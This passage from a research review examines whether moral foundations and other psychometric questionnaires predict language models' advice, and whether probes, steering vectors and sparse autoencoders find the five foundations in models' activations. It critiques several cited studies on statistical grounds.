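The sample of 16 models is too small to show that the relationship is absent. An observed correlation of .10 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -.42 to .57. Detecting a true correlation of .25 with 80% power would require about 120 independent models, whereas several of these 16 belong to the same families. Each test also used only one task, so another kind of moral advice might give a different result.

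Across the 16 models' advice scores, care correlated at .55 with loyalty but only at .32 with fairness. Authority correlated at .49 with loyalty and at about zero with purity. These correlations do not match the individualizing and binding groups well, but they can't rule the groups out, because with 16 models a correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant.

### Opposite results for racism and sexism

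The other two tests did worse, with moderate to strong negative correlations. To test for sexism, Jung and colleagues had models write reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations, and counted stereotyped words. To test for racism, they asked for housing recommendations in American cities and checked whether the models recommended wealthier neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Models that rejected racist statements most firmly tended to show the largest gap in wealth between the neighbourhoods they recommended to the two groups.

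Model size may explain part of this. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the racial gap rose steadily with size, from .86 in the 7B model to 3.21 in the 72B model. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap was .01 in the 1B model and above 2.3 in the two largest. A small model may know too little about a city's neighbourhoods to steer anyone by race, and may also be worse at recognising a racist statement. If so, greater knowledge would improve the questionnaire score and worsen the recommendations, even if the models did not differ in anything like an attitude.

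The three questionnaires nevertheless correlated with each other as they do in people. Models that scored higher on racism also scored higher on sexism. Authority scores correlated positively with benevolent sexism, the idea that women are pure and need men's protection, while fairness scores correlated negatively with hostile sexism. Psychologists would usually count such correlations as evidence that the questionnaires are valid, but a model that has learned to reject prejudiced statements and endorse fairness would produce much of the same pattern. Correlations between questionnaires are therefore weak evidence about behaviour, especially when one kind of training can affect the answers to all of them.

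### Questionnaires and generation probabilities

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Woojung Song, Dongmin Choi and colleagues measured how likely models were to produce certain replies, so they didn't need a judge. They used Schwartz's values and the Big Five personality traits, so the results apply to the moral foundations only by analogy.

Their material was 104 real requests and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people who valued benevolence tended to identify with a reply (a correlation of at least .30), it counted as a benevolence reply. For eight open-weight models, Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of every reply r to a scenario s:

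log P(r | s) = Σ log P(each token | s and the preceding tokens)

They averaged these figures for each value or trait, first within scenarios and then across them. This gave each model a second profile to compare with its questionnaire profile.

| Comparison within each model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two values questionnaires | .74 |
| Longer values questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 |
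| Shorter values questionnaire and reply probabilities | .28 |
| Two personality questionnaires | .77 |
| Longer personality questionnaire and reply probabilities | .26 |
| Shorter personality questionnaire and reply probabilities | .11 |

The correlations behind these averages differ widely between models. For the longer values questionnaire, the correlation was .72 in Qwen 2.5 72B and -.08 in Qwen 3 30B. The personality results are especially uncertain because each correlation is based on rankings of only five traits. With so few, even a correlation of .90 is not statistically significant.

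Some of the mismatch could come from how the replies are worded. If the replies that represent power use more predictable wording, every model will assign them higher probabilities. Power did rank higher in reply probabilities than on the longer questionnaire in all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower. But Song and colleagues found no such regularity for most other values, and the mismatch remained when they corrected for reply length. Comparing different models on the same value would remove this problem, since every model would be given the same replies.

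When Song and colleagues gave models demographic personas, the models' questionnaire answers shifted in the same directions as those of the corresponding human groups, but their reply probabilities did not. The large persona effects that Costa and colleagues found on the MFQ-30 may not carry over to ordinary conversations either.

### How well the scores predict people's behaviour

In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) tested whether MFQ and Morality-as-Cooperation scores predicted what people said they did in everyday life, such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. Both questionnaires predicted this behaviour poorly across three studies. Moral values worded for the specific situation predicted it somewhat better.

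In a review of earlier research, significant correlations between general moral values and specific behaviours did not exceed .2 to .3, so the values explained at most 4% to 9% of the variance in behaviour. The true figures may be lower, because studies with null results are less likely to be published. Many studies also rely on people's own reports, and someone who sees themselves as caring may report both caring values and caring behaviour. In the Turkish study, which observed behaviour in economic games instead of asking about it, the MFQ-2 hardly predicted contributions to the common pool.

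Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the weak link between values and behaviour to the steps between a general value and an action. A person has to notice that the value applies, decide what it requires, intend to act on it, and then act. At any of these steps, the situation can matter more than the value. They describe a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and so refuses to bend the rules for a friend. If the same friend and a stranger were drowning, the civil servant would probably save the friend rather than toss a coin.

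The MFQ also doesn't require respondents to choose between foundations, but dilemmas usually do. Suppose model G scores 5 on fairness and 4 on loyalty, while model H scores 2 on fairness and 3 on loyalty. If each follows its higher score, G will advise reporting an underperforming colleague and H will advise keeping quiet. G has the higher loyalty score but gives the less loyal advice, so loyalty scores would correlate negatively with loyal advice even though both models acted as their full profiles implied. Researchers could check for this by subtracting each model's average score from its loyalty score, or by using the difference between its scores on the two foundations in conflict.

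There is no good evidence that MFQ-30 scores predict behaviour less well in language models than in people. The human correlations are so low that the test by Jung and colleagues could not have distinguished them from zero. The evidence that models do worse is stronger for the other questionnaires. Jung and colleagues cite human studies in which higher sexism scores predicted harsher evaluations of female job candidates, whereas among models the correlation ran in the opposite direction. In the data that Song and colleagues used, people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, although identifying with a reply is another self-report and not a record of what people wrote.

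### Factor structure, answer format and safety training

A better factor structure would not fix the problem with reversed answer options. Jung and colleagues compared each answer with the same model's answer to the same item with the options reversed, so the result doesn't depend on whether loyalty and authority are separate or which items belong to purity. The sexism and racism questionnaires had the same problem. If a model chooses answers partly by their position, any score based on them will be unreliable.

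Safety training is a better explanation for the contradictory results on racism and sexism. As Jung and colleagues suggest, a direct statement that women are too easily offended may trigger a trained refusal or rejection, while a request for a reference letter does not. When Song and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items to make it less obvious what they measured, models' answers to items about the same value or trait became less consistent. This is further evidence that some of the consistency comes from recognising the topic, though not necessarily from safety training. Researchers could test the role of safety training by giving a model the same questionnaire and tasks before and after that training.

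A poor factor structure would more likely weaken a correlation than reverse it. Suppose that a loyalty score combines loyalty to country and loyalty to family in equal parts, that the two are unrelated, and that some behaviour correlates at .40 with loyalty to country but not with loyalty to family. The correlation with the total score is then

.40 / √2 = .28

The correlation would be negative only if loyalty to family made the behaviour less likely by more than loyalty to country made it more likely. That is possible for some dilemmas, such as whether to report a relative to the police, but it is unlikely to be the usual case.

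The weak results for the MFQ-30 could come from any of these causes, because Jung and colleagues used only whole subscale scores. They did not run a factor analysis, but separating the causes doesn't require one. Researchers could ask each item with the answer options in both orders, keep only the answers that stay the same, and test whether each item predicts several kinds of advice. If the items about country predicted advice about patriotism but the full loyalty score did not, the grouping of the items would be at fault. If no item predicted any of the advice, a better factor model wouldn't help.

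## Moral foundations in models' internal representations

A language model could represent the five foundations separately even if its questionnaire answers don't show it. Some researchers therefore look for the foundations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They find that texts about different foundations produce different activations. However, they nearly always start from texts already sorted into foundations, which limits what they can show about how many foundations there are.

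### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. We can treat such a list, h, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Most researchers in this area assume that a concept such as loyalty corresponds to a direction in this space.

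A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a concept. The researcher collects an activation vector h for each of a set of texts, some with the concept and some without, then finds weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for texts with the concept and negative for the others. If the probe also classifies new texts correctly, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out, this evidence is only correlational, so the model may not use the information.

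A steering vector tests for an effect. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually the average activation for texts about loyalty minus the average for comparison texts, and α sets how strongly v is applied. If the model's loyalty ratings rise as α increases, the vector influences them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions in a model's activations without being given a list of concepts. It learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, for example 64 out of about 131,000. Because it can use so few at a time, many of the directions, called features, come to respond to something specific, such as descriptions of physical suffering.

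### Five vectors in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues use steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. An earlier version of the paper covered two models, and the latest covers 14. Seven are base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven are versions of them trained further to follow instructions.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to at least 200 for each foundation and at least 200 for merely odd behaviour. They subtracted the average activation for the odd behaviour from the average for each foundation, which gave five vectors per layer. They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, scoring each post by projecting its activation onto a foundation's vector.

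In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its vector than non-moral comparison posts did, at least at the best layer, but the difference was modest. For a typical base model, a random post about authority outscored a random comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the researchers used the same posts to choose the layer where it was largest. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was reversed in a third of the layers. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

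They also measured, in standard deviations, how far apart the posts about any two foundations were. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at .06 to .27. Purity was far from the other four foundations in 12 models. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it was .82 from authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 models.

The closeness of loyalty and authority matches the human questionnaire data, but the position of fairness does not, since human factor analyses merge care and fairness more consistently than any other pair. Yu and colleagues suggest that the training text and later training both reward compliance, which would bring fairness, loyalty and authority together. Later training can't be the main cause, because six of the seven base models already show this pattern for fairness.

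A small distance is also ambiguous, because the model may hardly distinguish loyalty from authority, or a vector built from one-sentence vignettes may not carry over to Reddit posts. The loyalty vignettes were more positive in tone than the authority vignettes, so a vector that contrasts the two may partly measure tone.

According to the abstract, models distinguish the foundations in a way that aligns with human judgments. The human evidence is mainly the labels on the Reddit posts. 39 people, mostly doctoral students, also rated how wrong the vignettes were on a scale from 1 to 5. The original vignettes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, so the two sets describe about equally serious acts. Neither source includes correlations between the foundations in people, so neither can show that models arrange the foundations as people do.

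### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues then added each vector to the activations while the models answered the MFQ-2, at strengths of up to 20% of the activations' usual size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the vector's strength.

Some of these shifts were tiny. The reported slopes imply that the largest push raised scores on the five-point scale by about .28 points in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, but by only about .03 in the base version of Mistral 7B. Even a shift of .03 can fit a straight line almost perfectly, because the scores come directly from the model's answer probabilities and contain no sampling noise. The researchers also chose the most responsive layer for each foundation and did not compare their vectors with random ones.

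For the question of factor structure, the main gap is that the published steering results include only the score for the foundation being steered. They would look the same if the loyalty vector raised authority scores just as much. The fairness score also averages equality and proportionality, which are nearly unrelated in people, so a rise could come from either one.

In four models, the researchers replaced each vector with the sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to it. The sum changed scores more than the original vector did in 17 of 20 cases. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, using definitions of the five foundations and an option for none, and five people checked the descriptions. Some labels are convincing, such as care for graphic accounts of suffering. Others are doubtful, such as authority for job titles containing "assistant"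 and fairness for the quality of medical evidence. No feature received a confident loyalty label, which the researchers attribute to their limited sample of documents.

Finally, the study steered the models along the difference between care and authority and tested whether their answers to other questions changed. Scores on Schwartz's values moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, although some of these scores are averages of others and so don't count as separate successes. Stated political position moved as predicted in only four of 14 models, which doesn't support the study's claim to have recovered the link between binding foundations and conservatism seen in humans.

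### Spillover in the Norwegian study

In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Hans Andersen and David Dichas report scores for all five foundations, so readers can check whether steering a model on one foundation also changes its scores on the others. Their human data are answers from 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel, which Enstad and Finseraas (2024) had used to test the questionnaire's Norwegian translation in *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters*.

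In this sample, care and fairness correlated at .61, and the three binding foundations correlated with each other at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups were only .08 to .37. Alpha ranged from .62 for care to .72 for purity. After the standard correction for measurement error, care and fairness correlated at about .97, and loyalty and authority at about .96. Enstad and Finseraas found support for five factors with a clear divide between the two groups. The corrected correlations clearly show the divide, but they are too high within each group to give much support for five distinct foundations.

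Andersen and Dichas gave six open-weight models one questionnaire item at a time and calculated each score from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6. They excluded any model that did worse than people on the questionnaire's two attention checks. Three models failed. Their average scores still looked close to human because they gave similar answers to every item. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed the checks 99% of the time with the normal answer scale but only about 30% with the scale reversed. When the prompt told it to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, it passed about 98% of the time even with the reversed scale.

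To steer loyalty, they subtracted the activation for one sentence about betrayal from the activation for one sentence about loyalty, and added five times the result at layer 15. In both Qwen3 models, this nearly erased the differences between the foundations' scores. Steering toward loyalty left all five scores within .13 points of each other, on a scale from 6 to 36.

Google's Gemma 4 still distinguished between the foundations. The table gives its scores and the differences we would expect from the Norwegian data between two people whose loyalty scores are 4.7 points apart. For authority, the expected difference is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations times the loyalty gap, or .67 × (4.5/4.6) × 4.7 = 3.1.

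| Foundation | No steering | Toward loyalty | Toward betrayal | Difference between the two pushes | Expected difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | -2.9 | 1.6 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | -2.8 | 1.2 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The push toward loyalty raised authority and purity at least as much as loyalty. Andersen and Dichas conclude that the binding foundations are not separable from each other at this layer. But much of the spillover is a general flattening of the scores, since both pushes lowered the high ones and raised the low ones. A vector meant to raise care and fairness raised authority by 8.4 points and lowered care by 6.1. Moving all five scores to 29 would have had a similar effect, raising authority by 6.9 points and lowering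 care by 5.7.

Comparing the two loyalty pushes with each other removes any effect they share. Authority and purity scores still differ between the two about as much as loyalty scores do. This is more than the raw human correlations imply, but close to what they imply after correction for measurement error in the loyalty scores (4.3 for authority and 4.6 for purity). Care and fairness move the opposite way, so in Gemma 4 this vector seems to trade one group of foundations against the other. The human data don't show this trade-off, since Norwegians with higher loyalty scores tend to score slightly higher on care and fairness too.

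This is weak evidence about the structure of the model's values. It comes from one pair of sentences in one model, and the researchers chose the strength using a different model, which had failed the attention checks. It also compares differences between people with changes within a single model.

### What vectors built from labelled texts can settle

Subtracting the average activation for one set of texts from the average for another gives a vector, whichever texts are chosen. If Yu and colleagues had sorted their vignettes into the seven foundations of Zakharin and Bates, they would have got seven vectors, and sorting them into Shweder's three ethics would have given three. Those vectors would probably also separate new texts, because stories about flags and stories about families use different words. We therefore can't use successful separation to decide which factor model is right.

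The vignettes also make the foundations easier to separate. The prompt for new vignettes about emotional harm ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups, so the vectors may partly reflect whether a boss or a team appears in the story.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes for six foundations, including liberty, on three small models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones on a similar topic with nearly perfect accuracy. Probes for grammatical tense and number were also nearly perfect, so high accuracy doesn't show that a category has a special role in the model.

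The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The average cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was .26 for the foundations and .013 for six non-moral concepts. The foundations therefore share something, though Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge in general. The directions did not divide into individualizing and binding groups, but with only six foundations, the significance test could not have detected such a division no matter how clear it was.

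Reblitz-Richardson also calculated directions from 30 of the original vignettes and compared them with those from the main sentences, a version of Campbell and Fiske's test in which the two sets of texts are the two methods. Directions for the same foundation had similarities of only .07 (authority) to .21 (liberty) across the two sets, while directions for different foundations within the main set averaged .41. Similarity therefore depended more on the source of the text than on the foundation. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction, and a shared neutral baseline raises the similarities within each set, but the result is still a reason not to treat any one vector as the model's loyalty direction.

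Yu and colleagues think the separation of the foundations supports moral pluralism over theories that reduce morality to harm. Like factor analysis, this evidence can't settle that dispute, because even if all moral judgment were about harm, a model would need to distinguish harm to a child from harm to a nation in order to predict text about them.

A separable concept also need not be a value that the model acts on. A model must represent loyalty to follow a story about treason, whether or not it gives loyalty any weight in its advice. Steering shows that adding a direction can change a model's answers. To show that the model relies on the direction, researchers would have to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. Reblitz-Richardson removed foundation directions but did not make that comparison. Both steering studies also measured questionnaire answers,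 which poorly predict the advice models give.

### Looking for structure without labels

An analysis without preset labels could find a different number of dimensions, or group the texts in a way that no theory predicted. Reblitz-Richardson took a step toward such an analysis by having an algorithm cluster the 7B model's activations for the moral sentences by similarity alone. The clusters hardly matched the foundations. The best layer scored .032 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

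The foundations are therefore not the main way these activations differ, even though a probe can find them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the clusters reflect the moral component that the foundations share. This seems unlikely, because every sentence in the analysis was moral, and a component they all share would not divide them. Topic or sentence structure could easily matter more to the clustering. The clusters were also poorly separated, so the analysis did not find a clear alternative to the foundations.

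The test also relied partly on labels, since Claude had written the sentences to fit the six foundations. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) proposes using sparse autoencoders on varied, unstructured text to discover a model's moral dimensions, which may differ from human ethical categories. Researchers could collect the features that respond to moral passages and check which tend to be active together. If features for patriotism and family loyalty were rarely active together, and changing the patriotism features affected the model's advice about countries but not families, that would be evidence against a single loyalty value in that model.
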